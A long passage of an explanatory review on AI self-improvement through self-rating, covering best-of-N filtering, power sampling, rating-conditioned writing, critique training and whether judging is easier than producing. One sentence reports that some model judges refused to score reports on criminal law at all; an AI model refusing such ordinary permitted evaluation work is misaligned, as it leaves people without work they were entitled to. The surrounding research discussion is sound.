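Reinforcement learning can sometimes avoid the requirement through exploration. The training gives a bonus for trying unfamiliar responses and uses the scores already seen to estimate which others might score well. The number of samples needed then depends on how well scores generalise from one response to another, not on C. In a simplified class of models described by d numbers, this number grows as a power of d, while the fine-tuning variant can need exponentially many samples. The proof also requires the most likely response to be more probable than every other by a fixed factor. None of the paper's experiments use exploration, so it is unclear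 how much large language models would benefit.

Exploration helps the model find responses with a high self-reward, but it doesn't make those responses better. All the theorems concern how to reach the most likely response. The paper assumes that this response is also a good one, and tests that assumption separately.

### The experiments

Huang and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-3.5 and several small ones from Microsoft's Phi family, on six sets of questions. Two sets covered mathematics (GSM8K and the harder MATH), one contained true-or-false logic puzzles (ProntoQA), and three were multiple-choice tests in college biology, physics and chemistry. Each model wrote 50 answers to each question, for up to 256 questions per set, and the filter kept the most likely one.

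The kept answers were more accurate than single random samples for all 42 combinations of model and test. Greedy decoding, which generates only one answer, was harder to beat. Every model's kept answers beat it on at least one test, and every test had at least one model whose kept answers did so, but in many combinations they did not. Most of the gain came within the first 10 or 20 answers.

In some cases accuracy fell as N grew. Llama-3.2-3B was weak enough on some tests that its likelihoods were a poor guide to which answers were correct. With GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, the filter picked answers that skipped the written reasoning. Every additional token multiplies a response's probability by a number below 1, so shorter responses tend to have higher likelihoods. Dividing the log-likelihood by response length generally worked better, and so did a majority vote.

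Nearly every batch of 50 answers contained at least one correct one. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that a better self-reward could achieve more. On four of the six tests this is weak evidence, because 50 random guesses would also almost always include the right option.

They then tried the fine-tuning variant on four promising combinations. The table gives the relative gain in accuracy over greedy decoding with the original model, averaged over three training runs:

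| Model | Test | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | MATH | 19.2% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | ProntoQA | 12.5% |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | 8.9% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | GSM8K | 1.8% |

These figures are for the best version of each model found during training, so they are somewhat optimistic. Phi-3.5-Mini did not fully match what best-of-50 achieved without training. Mistral-7B first got much worse and spent about 90% of its training recovering. Still, the models learned to give better answers on a single try without any outside judgment of those answers, as the hidden-knowledge account predicts.

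None of this tests stated ratings. Huang and colleagues note that their definition covers a model that rates its answers when asked, but they ran no such experiment. Coverage could be a bigger problem with ratings, because the model might almost never write the answer it rates highest, whereas the likeliest answer is by definition the one it writes most often. A rating also doesn't have to favour short or conventional text, so it could be a better guide than likelihood, but it could also add its own mistakes.

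Iyengar's point that a judge must be accurate about the answers it scores highest applies to any self-reward. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) treat best-of-N as a competition between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring wrong ones. They propose a way to estimate when drawing more answers will start to make results worse.

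### Sharpening without training

If the original model can already produce better answers, a good enough sampling method should find them without any training. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by drawing responses from p(y | x)⁴, the distribution that the reinforcement-learning variant targets when β = 1/3.

Users of language models often lower the sampling temperature, which looks like sharpening whole responses but sharpens each token separately, without accounting for what can follow it. A temperature of 1/4, for example, raises each next-token probability to the fourth power and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the two-token example, this chooses a as the first token only 16% of the time, because responses starting with b have a larger total probability. Sharpening whole responses chooses a 61% of the time, because a leads to the single most likely response.

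Nobody can compute the sharpened distribution over all responses directly, so Karan and Du approximate it step by step. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The program picks a random position in the text so far and has the model rewrite everything after it. It then compares the old and new versions by their likelihood to the fourth power, with a correction for how easily the model proposes each one. If the new version scores higher, it always replaces the old one. If it scores lower, it replaces the old one with a probability that depends on the size of the gap. After ten attempts, the model adds the next block. On MATH-500, this took about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

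The results below are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model for mathematics. HumanEval is a set of programming problems. The reinforcement learning used mathematics problems with known answers.

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Sharpened responses | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

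Sharpening nearly matched reinforcement learning on mathematics and science and beat it on programming. But a low temperature, which requires no extra computation, accounts for two thirds to four fifths of the gain over ordinary sampling. Sharpening's largest lead over reinforcement learning in Karan and Du's results was about 60 points, on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini, partly because reinforcement learning on mathematics had made that model worse at programming.

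They also found that the fourth power worked better than higher ones, so the most likely response is not the best target even when the model can get close to it. The right amount of sharpening also depends on the question. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared powers from 1 to 16 on 20 problems from MATH-500 and found that no single power suited all of them.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) later applied Karan and Du's method to three other small models, with less favourable results. On MATH-500, the method added 2.4 to 3.5 points over ordinary sampling, which already used a fairly low temperature. On problems from the AIME, a hard mathematics competition for school students, it gave no consistent gain, while reinforcement learning almost doubled the accuracy of the smaller Qwen model. AIME problems need longer answers, and the method also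 left more of these unfinished or stuck in repetition. On MATH-500, it made the smaller Qwen model more reliable on problems the model could already solve, but did not increase the number solved at least once in eight attempts, which was 400 of 500, compared with 408 for ordinary sampling.

Sharpening can even make a majority vote less accurate. In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026), a vote sharpened by likelihood scored 2 to 18 points lower than a plain vote in all six comparisons on mathematics and physics problems. On programming problems, sharpening helped two models and hurt a third.

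### New abilities or more frequent ones?

A related dispute is whether reinforcement learning with known answers teaches a model new abilities or mostly makes it use existing ones more often. This training brings in outside information, since each reward depends on whether an answer was right. If even this mostly reinforces existing abilities, a model that trains on its own ratings probably can't do much more.

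The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training only makes rare correct answers more common, the original model should catch up with the trained one given enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that the original model does catch up, and concluded that the training brought out no new reasoning abilities.

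Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern on 120 AIME problems. The trained Qwen model solved 19.8% with one attempt and the original solved 10.3%, but both solved about 61% with 256 attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a few of these may be lucky guesses. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that a model got wrong under greedy decoding before training and right afterwards. The original model solved all of them within 64 attempts.

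Zhang and colleagues also found something close to Gwern's picture of a model that is uncertain which task it faces. The trained model began its answers with "Alright", which the original model rarely did. Forcing the original to start with that word raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from reinforcement learning. They recovered 90% of the gain by using the trained model's top token wherever it differed from the original's, which was about 4% of the text. But the right choices at those places are hard to imitate. Simple rules for inserting "Wait", a word the trained model used often, made the original model much worse.

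Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can also add new abilities. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a family of puzzles that a model never fully solved in 128 attempts each. After reinforcement learning in stages, it solved all of the test puzzles. Training may only have made an extremely rare ability common, since 128 failures don't prove that a model can never succeed, but the difference would hardly matter to a user. A survey, *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), classifies about a third of the mathematics and programming studies it covers as reporting higher pass@k, and treats the question as open.

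According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), another survey, training on a stronger model's answers does raise pass@k, probably because the stronger model supplies knowledge that the weaker one lacked. A copy of the same model acting as judge can't supply such knowledge.

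## Can a model simply be asked for a highly rated answer?

Filtering requires many drafts for each answer kept. A language model will continue any text, including text that begins with a rating, so a user could instead type "Short story, readers' rating: 10/10" and let the model write the story underneath. If this worked as well as filtering, the model would need to write only one draft instead of dozens.

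### Rating first or rating last

A rated story consists of a story y and a rating r, and the chain rule splits their joint probability in either order:

p(y | x) × p(r | x, y) = p(r | x) × p(y | x, r)

The left side describes writing a story and then rating it, while the right side describes choosing a rating and then writing a story to match. Dividing both sides by p(r | x) gives Bayes' rule, which shows that stories written to match a rating r have the same distribution, p(y | x, r), as stories written first and kept only if they are rated r. If a model's predictions in both orders came from one joint distribution, asking for a rating would therefore produce the same distribution of stories as filtering for it.

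For example, suppose 20% of a model's stories are good, and the judge gives a 10 to half of the good ones and to 5% of the rest. Then 14 stories in 100 get a 10, and 10 of those 14 (71%) are good. Filtering for 10s therefore takes about seven drafts per story kept. If a perfectly consistent model were given the heading "10/10", its first draft would be good 71% of the time.

Nothing in training makes a real model consistent in this way. Documents that open with a rating differ from documents that close with one. A page headed "10/10" is often a review, for example, so the most likely continuation may be praise for a film. So even a perfect predictor of internet text would give different distributions for the two orders.

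The two orders also require different computations. A filter has the finished story in front of it. With the rating first, the model has to choose the opening word before there is a story to rate. The correct probabilities are

p(first word | x, r) ∝ p(first word | x) × p(r | x, first word)

where the last factor is the chance that a story with this opening will end up with rating r, averaged over every possible continuation. The model needs a forecast like this at every word. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, make the same point about written critiques: a critique exists only once the response is complete, so it can't guide the writing step by step. A rough forecast may be enough for a story. It isn't for the factors of 8,633, where a judge can multiply 89 by 97 to check an answer, but the heading "correct answer"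 gives the model no help in finding 89.

Luo and colleagues also gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, the problems of MATH-500 and told it which critique its answer should get. Its accuracy was 76.2% when the critique was full of praise and 77.4% when it called the answer incoherent and incomplete. Asking for either critique made almost no difference, at least with this model and wording.

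### Whose standards does a rating carry?

A model that predicts text accurately will predict the rating that usually appears in that kind of document, which may not be the rating a competent reader would give, as the argument assumes. On a fan site where nearly every comment is friendly, a 10 means little, and an editor might give the same story a 6. A more accurate model would imitate the friendly fans more closely and would be no stricter as a judge. jmilldotdev's label "Team rating" referred to a team that didn't exist, so GPT-3 had to infer the team's standards from the rest of the prompt.

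Standards affect training too. Luo and colleagues had another model, GPT-5-nano, write each critique in two styles, one like a casual user's and one like a professional reviewer's. A small Qwen model averaged 27.0% on five mathematics tests before training, 32.8% after training on the user's critiques, and 35.3% after training on the reviewer's.

Very high ratings cause a different problem. Bayes' rule divides by p(r | x), so the result is undefined for a rating that never occurs. The model will still write something under the heading "15/10", but people mostly write "15/10" as a joke, so the model may respond jokingly too. If a rating is rare, the model has seen few examples of how answers with that rating differ from answers rated slightly lower.

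Luo and colleagues are more hopeful about rare feedback. They draw a comparison with image generators, which can combine captions from their training data to draw "a banana surfing on the ocean" even if that data contains no such picture. A model trained on critiques such as "correct but long-winded" and "short but wrong" might similarly learn to write a correct, short answer.

Adding a label to the prompt, as in "write a 10/10 story" instead of "write a story", may add little for a model trained as an assistant, because reinforcement learning on ratings has already moved its outputs toward highly rated answers. Luo and colleagues explain the Qwen result similarly, saying that the chat model had never learned to vary its behaviour with the critique because it had trained only on verified good answers. A model straight from pre-training has more to gain from a label, since without one it might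 be continuing a beginner's homework. In the reply to harsimony, Gwern gave "English to French:" as an example of a prompt that brings out untapped ability.

Chat training also changes a model's ratings. The model's "8/10" becomes the kind of reply that training rewarded instead of a forecast of what some reader would write, which could make it more careful or merely more polite. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, found that some judges refused to score reports on criminal law at all.

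### Learning from labelled examples

If a model doesn't connect a label with quality, training can teach it the connection. The idea comes from research on game-playing and robot control. Researchers collect recorded runs, label each with the total reward it earned, and train a model to predict the next action from the situation and the label. The user can then ask for good behaviour by entering a high reward as the label. Decision Transformer is the best-known method of this kind, and it uses the same type of network as a language model. The rewards come from the game or task, not from the model.

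Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, analysed these methods. With unlimited data, the trained model chooses an action a in situation s with probability

β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

where β is the recorded behaviour and g is the total reward the user asks for. This is the filter's formula again, applied one action at a time. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that it gives the best possible behaviour if actions have predictable results, the user asks for the right number, and that number occurs in the data. They also describe what goes wrong otherwise.

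Chance is one reason that asking for a highly rated answer can fail. Suppose one action always earns 0.99, and another earns 1 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise. A user who asks for 1 gets the second action every time, with an average reward of 0.01. Similarly, suppose every reader gives a plain story a 9, while an eccentric one gets a 10 from one reader in ten and a 3 from the rest. A request for a 10 selects the eccentric story, whose average rating is 3.7. A filter that keeps only 10s has the same problem. Averaging several ratings before labelling each story would prevent it.

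Sometimes no requested rating will make the model act as well as it could. Suppose 10% of the recorded runs use a good action, which succeeds 90% of the time. The other 90% use a bad action, which succeeds 10% of the time. Half of the successful runs then used the bad action, so a model asked for success uses each action half the time. It succeeds in 50% of its attempts, up from 18% in the recordings, but always using the good action would give 90%.

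Brandfonbrener and colleagues bound the gap between the reward requested and the reward obtained by

ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

Here ε is the probability that an action has an unusual result, α is the share of recorded runs that earned the requested reward, and H is the number of steps. For a single step with ε = 0.001, the bound is about 0.01 if one run in ten earned the requested reward. If only one run in a thousand did, the bound exceeds 1, which is the most any step can earn, so it gives no guarantee.

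Adding a word to a text always has the same immediate result, so any randomness in writing comes from the judge. If the judge always gives the same text the same verdict, ε is zero and the remaining difficulty is coverage. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a task with H steps and no randomness in which a model needs on the order of 10^(H/2) recorded runs before a label makes it prefer the better first move, or about ten billion runs for 20 steps. Methods that learn the value of each step separately avoid this problem.

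Methods based on labels also can't, in general, join the good first half of one run to the good second half of another. This is a reason to doubt that a model will combine the virtues named in different critiques. But the result only rules out a guarantee that holds for every task, and a language model's training text includes enough about brevity and correctness for it to have learned something about how to combine them. Tests on language models are needed to show whether that is enough.

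### Labels on text

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) describes an early version of this approach for language models. A separate scoring function rated each sentence or line of the training text. Segments that scored above a threshold got a "good" marker before them, and the rest got a "bad" marker. After training, the model was given the "good" marker and generated text from there. The aims included less toxic text and fewer leaks of personal information.

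The markers somewhat reduced the model's general language ability. The researchers suspected this was because unmarked text had become unfamiliar to it, and leaving some of the training text unmarked probably helps. When they added the markers to an existing model by fine-tuning, both its ability and its behaviour got worse for roughly the first 100 million tokens.

Luo and colleagues replaced the markers with full critiques. A small Qwen model wrote eight responses to each problem. They kept the problems that had both right and wrong responses, chose one of each, and had GPT-5-nano critique both. They then trained the model to produce each response from the problem and its critique, with the critique placed first. In theory, the best solution to this task is exactly the filtered distribution, so training pushes the rating-first order toward agreement with the rating-last order.

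This time the critique made a large difference. On MATH-500, the trained model got 68.5% with a critique full of praise and 17.1% with a harsh one. The model got 63.8% without this training, so asking for a bad answer lowered accuracy by about 47 points, while asking for a good one raised it by about 5. The gains were smaller because a model can easily write a bad answer on request, but praise can't supply mathematics it hasn't learned.

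In a second stage, the model wrote new responses with praise in the prompt, and GPT-5-nano wrote a fresh critique of each. The model trained on its response together with the critique it actually received. If the praise hadn't led to a good response, the model learned to associate that response with criticism instead. The table compares both stages with methods that use correctness or numerical scores, by average accuracy:

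| Training of the Qwen model | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Fine-tuning on correct responses only | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| First stage with critiques | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| Correct responses, then reinforcement learning | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Both stages with critiques | 38.7% | 47.8% |

A plain filter did slightly better than critiques in the first stage, and the two approaches ended up about equal. The filter had the advantage of using known answers, but the critiques also got some benefit from them, since known answers determined which responses GPT-5-nano criticised.

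The second stage was unstable when the praise mentioned brevity. Short responses received praise for being concise, and training on them made later responses shorter still, until the length collapsed. Removing critiques about length solved the problem.

Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, again used labels in pre-training, but on a much larger scale. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B rate documents for writing style, expertise, educational value, accuracy and efficiency, and then they put a label from "low" to "high" in front of each document. A 7.5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with labels on the mathematics and programming documents averaged 48.7% across a range of tests, compared with 43.1% for ordinary training. On GSM8K, it scored 50.2%, compared with 35.8%.

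The ordinary model could also use the labels at test time, so the gain came from the training and not just from a better prompt. In a related experiment, models trained with labels did about as well as ordinary models when the prompt had no label, which suggests that the label brings out the better answers. Labels helped less in later fine-tuning, where they raised average scores by 0.8 to 1.7 points. Cui and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the data, which people had already selected for quality. Written critiques scored 2.6 points higher on average than other forms of feedback.

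These results are good evidence that a model can learn to match its writing to a quality label. They are weaker evidence for the proposal, because another model supplied the ratings. In Cui and colleagues' pre-training, the rated texts weren't the model's own answers either. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes training a model both to respond to critiques and to predict them, but a separate provider supplies the critiques. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) is closer to the proposal because the model criticises its own failed attempts at multiple-choice science questions, but the prompt for the critique includes the letter of the correct answer.

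A model that learns to follow critiques can also follow wrong ones. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this risk for this whole family of methods. Critiques are more likely to be wrong when the writer and the critic have the same gaps in their knowledge.

### Fitting the answer into the context

A judge needs the question, the whole answer and enough rated examples to know what the numbers mean, all in its context at once. If the answer is a story and the last chapter doesn't fit, the judge rates the story without its ending. Without room for the examples, it has to use whatever rating scale it learned in training.

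Answers now rarely exceed a judge's input limit, even the long ones that Chen and colleagues collected, which average about 9,250 tokens, or 7,000 words. In some of their tests, though, an answer, a reference text and a list of criteria together exceeded the limit. The more serious question is how well a judge uses text that does fit.

*LongRM* (2025) tested how well models choose the better of two responses based on a long text. At only 4K tokens, every model's accuracy fell below 50%, the level expected from random guessing. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0% on long reasoning problems at 128K. Poor judgment alone couldn't produce a score that low, so the model was probably failing to give usable verdicts.

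Newer judges do much better. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compares models on 216 pairs of responses with contexts of 4K to 64K tokens. GPT-5.6 chose the better response about 82% of the time, Opus 72% and Haiku 71%. The sample contained at most 17 items at 64K, too few to draw strong conclusions about the longest inputs.

In those tests, the long text is mostly background material. Judging a long answer is different because the judge has to assess how the whole answer is organised and whether its parts agree. Chen and colleagues compared model judges with human experts on research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing, long reasoning and medical reviews. Across 32 combinations of judge and method, the judges agreed with the experts 56% of the time on average, and 67% with the best combination, where guessing between two answers would give 50%. The judges included GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash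 but not the strongest models of late 2026, and they judged texts by people and other models, not specifically their own.

On creative writing the judges agreed with the experts 58% of the time. In the bell-curve model of quality and ratings, the share of pairs that a judge orders correctly is

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

so 58% corresponds to a correlation ρ of about 0.24. Best-of-16 with such a judge would raise quality by about 0.43 standard deviations, less than a perfect judge gains by choosing between two drafts. This is a rough conversion, because the test pairs weren't random drafts from a single model.

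Length explains only part of the difficulty. Agreement generally fell with length for surveys, long reasoning and one of two sets of research reports. Agreement didn't fall for creative writing, and it rose for some judges.

In one failure, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a molecule whose orientation was uncertain. The response ran to about 12,000 tokens, mostly general background, with only a few sentences on the orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. A filter that relied on this judge would favour broad answers that don't address the question.

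Reference answers or other reference material raised average agreement from 53% to 59%. On the long reasoning problems, where the judge could compare final answers, agreement rose from 55% to 82%. A model judging its own work usually has no such reference.

### Rated attempts in the prompt

Long contexts also allow the proposal's third use of ratings, which is to put earlier answers and their scores into the next prompt. OPRO, a 2023 method, worked this way. According to *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026), this approach gave strong results on improving prompts and on combinatorial problems. OPRO's scores were measured results, such as how many questions a model answered correctly with a given prompt.

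Song and colleagues used the model's own scores in two of their experiments. One used the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 wrote a solution in four steps, and GPT-4.1 with a different prompt rated each step from 0 to 3 for how likely the remaining numbers were to reach 24. With each new prompt, the researchers switched between asking for something new and asking for the best answer based on the attempts so far.

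After 50 attempts, this approach had solved 90% of the puzzles. Fifty independent attempts solved 49%, with a program that had the true answers picking out the successes. The 90% also counts any puzzle with at least one correct attempt, so it shows that GPT-4.1 found more solutions, not that its ratings identified them. Users can check a solution in this game with simple arithmetic, but they have no such check for most writing.

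In the other experiment, the task was to write four paragraphs, each ending in a given sentence. GPT-4.1 scored each attempt for coherence by comparing it with a reference paragraph. After a correction for length, an automatic judge preferred the fiftieth attempt to the highest-rated of 50 independent drafts 94% of the time. It preferred the fiftieth attempt to the output of Reflexion, a method in which the model writes reflections on its earlier attempts, 59% of the time.

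Song and colleagues found that results got worse when they replaced every score with zero or kept only the last three attempts. They also found that lengthening Qwen3-32B's context from 8K to 32K tokens slightly raised the share of AIME problems it solved, from 40.0% to 46.7%. They expect that self-ratings can improve results less than outside scores can.

In *Learning to Self-Evolve*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to improve its own context. It did this better than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on database queries and general questions. But the training rewarded each edit to the context by how much it improved measured performance, so the gains depended on outside information.

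Researchers also disagree about whether the scores in the prompt have any effect. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested six models on four benchmarks. Reversing the scores, randomising them or removing them left the improvement almost unchanged, even when the prompt told the model to use them. Shuffled or corrupted attempts worked as well as real ones. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the models take in the scores but hardly learn from them.

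This is hard to reconcile with the drop that Song and colleagues saw when every score was zero. But the tasks and prompts differed, and a prompt full of zeros may worsen a model's answers more than a prompt without scores would. To test whether self-ratings help on a particular task, a user can run the same prompts with the scores shuffled. If the answers improve just as much, the self-ratings aren't causing the improvement.

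## Is judging an answer easier for a model than producing it?

Step 4 of the argument, that judging an answer is easier than producing one, began as an intuition. Researchers have since tested it, and their results seem to conflict, partly because "easier" can mean two things.

The claim that judging an answer is easier than producing it can mean that the judge's verdicts are correct more often than the writer's answers. It can also mean that the judge ranks the writer's answers to a prompt better than chance, which is enough for filtering them.

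Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly but judges only 70% of answers correctly, whether the answers are right or wrong. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 63 of the 90 right ones and 3 of the 10 wrong ones. Of the 66 accepted answers, 95% are right, so discarding the rejected answers improves accuracy even though the model is much less accurate at judging answers than at producing them.

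Suppose a model answers only 10% of questions correctly and, as a judge, accepts one answer in ten at random. Out of 100 answers, it will on average accept 1 right one and 9 wrong ones, and reject 9 right ones and 81 wrong ones. So 82 of its 100 verdicts are correct, compared with 10 of its 100 answers. But this judging doesn't improve the output, because only 10% of the accepted answers are right, the same as before filtering.

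By Bayes' rule, a filter raises the share of right answers only if it passes right answers more often than wrong ones, and this must be true among answers to the same question. A judge that gives a 9 to every answer to an easy question and a 3 to every answer to a hard one will look accurate across a test, but it can't pick the better of two answers to one question.

### Reasons for and against

The main reason to expect judging to be easier is that checking often takes less work than searching. Graph colouring, for example, means colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. Ten points and three colours allow 59,049 colourings. Checking one of them means looking at each connection once, and a network of ten points drawn without crossing lines has at most 24. Problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly form a class called NP. Nobody knows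 a fast way to find solutions to the hardest problems in NP, and finding a model's most likely response is at least as hard as those.

A judge also has less to write. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, point out that a verdict is usually a choice between a few tokens, such as "True" and "False", while an answer is a sequence of tokens, each chosen from the full vocabulary. They also distinguish gaps between judging and producing that come from computation from those that come from factual knowledge or taste. Recognising a name is easier than recalling it, for example, and a reader can admire prose they couldn't write. The gap for the short stories is one of taste.

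The argument from NP assumes that the judge carries out the check. A program that checks a graph colouring examines every connection, but a language model predicts the text of a verdict. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, argue that a problem's computational difficulty should be largely irrelevant if a language model mostly retrieves something similar to its training data. If that data contains many solved problems and few worked checks, producing a solution could be easier for the model than checking one.

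A model that doesn't know a fact, as in the village election example, may also be no better at checking it than at supplying it.

### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the claim about ranking into a number. Let u(x, y) be the true quality of answer y to prompt x, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let J(f) be the average quality of model f's answers over a set of prompts. A judge g rates each answer, and a rule turns the rating into a weight w. For a simple filter, w is 1 for kept answers and 0 for the rest. The generation-verification gap is

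gap(f, g) = J(f[w]) − J(f)

where f[w] is the model's output distribution reweighted by w. In self-judging, f and g are the same model.

For a single prompt, the average quality after filtering is E[w × u]/E[w], where E stands for the average over the model's answers. Subtracting the original average E[u] leaves

gap = Cov(w, u)/E[w]

The covariance Cov(w, u) is E[w × u] − E[w] × E[u]. It is positive if better answers tend to get higher weights. In the example with the 90% writer, it is 0.63 − 0.66 × 0.90 = 0.036, and dividing by 0.66 gives a gap of about 5.5 percentage points. The judge's absolute accuracy doesn't appear in the formula.

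A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap. For each prompt, they divide the gain by the distance between the model's average quality and a perfect score, and they average the results over prompts. A rise from 90% to 95.5% on a prompt gives a relative gap of 55%.

### Mathematics

On GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, Song and colleagues tested 21 models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. The models had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and had been through pre-training only. Each wrote 128 answers to each of about 1,300 problems and then judged every answer once. The table shows the Qwen-1.5 family when the filter kept answers that the model rated 8 or higher out of 10, after writing a short justification:

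| Parameters | Accuracy before filtering | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3% | 0.0 | −0.1% |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8% | 1.0 | 3.1% |
| 4 billion | 50.2% | 2.1 | 6.9% |
| 7 billion | 53.2% | 1.8 | 5.5% |
| 14 billion | 63.9% | 1.7 | 8.0% |
| 32 billion | 70.3% | 1.8 | 8.4% |
| 72 billion | 74.6% | 2.5 | 15.0% |

The gap stays at about two points in models with 4 billion parameters or more, while the relative gap mostly grows with size. Song and colleagues suggest that the relative gap rises in proportion to the logarithm of the computation used in pre-training. They call the rise monotonic, although the relative gap falls between 4 and 7 billion parameters. They found no such pattern in two of the three families of chat models they tested.

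Using different models as writer and judge helps to explain the table. The gap grew when a larger model judged the same writer, and shrank when the same judge was given a larger writer, because a better writer's mistakes are harder to detect. When a model judges itself, a larger model is better at judging, but its answers are also harder to judge.

Song and colleagues conclude that small models can't improve themselves in this way. Their figures clearly support this for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model, but the smallest Qwen-2 and Llama-2 models had positive gaps with most ways of judging.

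How the model was asked to judge made a large difference. In one version, the judge immediately answered "Correct" or "Incorrect", and the filter kept the 20% of answers with the highest probability of "Correct". Filtering this way lowered the accuracy of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model by 5.6 points. Asking the same model for a short justification before a yes-or-no verdict raised accuracy by 1.8 points. Combining methods often helped. For example, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model gained 5.3 points from immediate verdicts and 2.8 from scores, but 7.7 when an answer had to pass both filters.

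The models also tended to score answers generously, and 10 was the most common score for every model whose scores Song and colleagues plotted. These scores would be poor absolute ratings, but a cut-off of 8 still removed more wrong answers than right ones.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, reached a more negative conclusion. They asked 14 models, up to GPT-4-turbo, to choose the best answer from lists of their own answers, then compared it with one picked at random from the same list, which directly tests ranking. Only two comparisons showed a statistically significant gain across mathematics, trivia, questions about common misconceptions and open-ended requests. The average change on GSM8K was −0.8 points.

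Five of the models appear in both papers, which makes it possible to compare the GSM8K results. The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model | Choosing from a list (Jiang and colleagues) | Yes-or-no verdicts (Song and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Llama-2 70B | +2.2 | +4.0 |
| Llama-3 8B | −3.6 | +2.7 |
| Llama-3 70B | +1.1 | +3.9 |

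The two papers' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. In both, the 70-billion-parameter models gain a few points and the smaller Llama-2 models gain little or nothing. The results are clearly opposite only for Llama-3 8B. With one choice for each of 1,319 problems, even a true gain of two points is hard to distinguish from chance. Jiang and colleagues also gave any unusable reply the score of the worst answer on the list, which slightly lowers the judge's result.

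Some of their other results suggest why the gains are small. When they replaced the wrong answers on the lists with obviously wrong ones, for example by multiplying or dividing a number by 100, the models chose much better. So the models could tell right answers from wrong ones when the difference was large, but their own mistakes were usually too plausible for them to detect.

Jiang and colleagues suspect that training on next-token prediction favours writing over judging. Two models trained instead to fill in missing text improved by 4 to 6 points on trivia. But their training data also differed from that of the other models, so this is weak evidence about the cause.

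### Puzzles

If the argument from NP carried over to language models, puzzles should show the largest gaps. Song and colleagues used 288 four-by-four sudoku puzzles. To verify a solution, a judge only has to check four rows, four columns and four blocks, and make sure the given numbers are still in place.

Only three of the largest models gained noticeably. Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering raised this by 17 points to about 26%, a far larger gain than any model made in mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing, and neither did the largest Llama-2 and Llama-3 models. Song and colleagues suggest that models have seen many checks of mathematical solutions in training but few checks of sudoku grids, so a smaller model can't do even this easy check reliably. A model may therefore be unable to check an answer even when checking is much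 easier than solving the problem.

Stechly and colleagues found worse results with GPT-4. They tested it on the Game of 24, graph colouring, and Blocksworld, which involves planning how to rearrange stacks of blocks. They also used a version of Blocksworld with the actions and objects renamed, so that the model couldn't rely on familiar wording. GPT-4 proposed a solution, then checked and criticised it in response to a separate prompt. If it rejected the solution, it tried again with the criticism and all earlier attempts in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds.

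The table shows the results on 100 puzzles of each kind. The acceptance rates come from a separate test of GPT-4's verdicts:

| Puzzle | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Solved in one try | Solved after self-criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 79.3% | 10.4% | 5% | 3% |
| Graph colouring | 4.2% | 6.5% | 16% | 2% |
| Blocksworld | 84.5% | 18.6% | 40% | 55% |
| Blocksworld, renamed | 2.9% | 0.5% | 4% | 0% |

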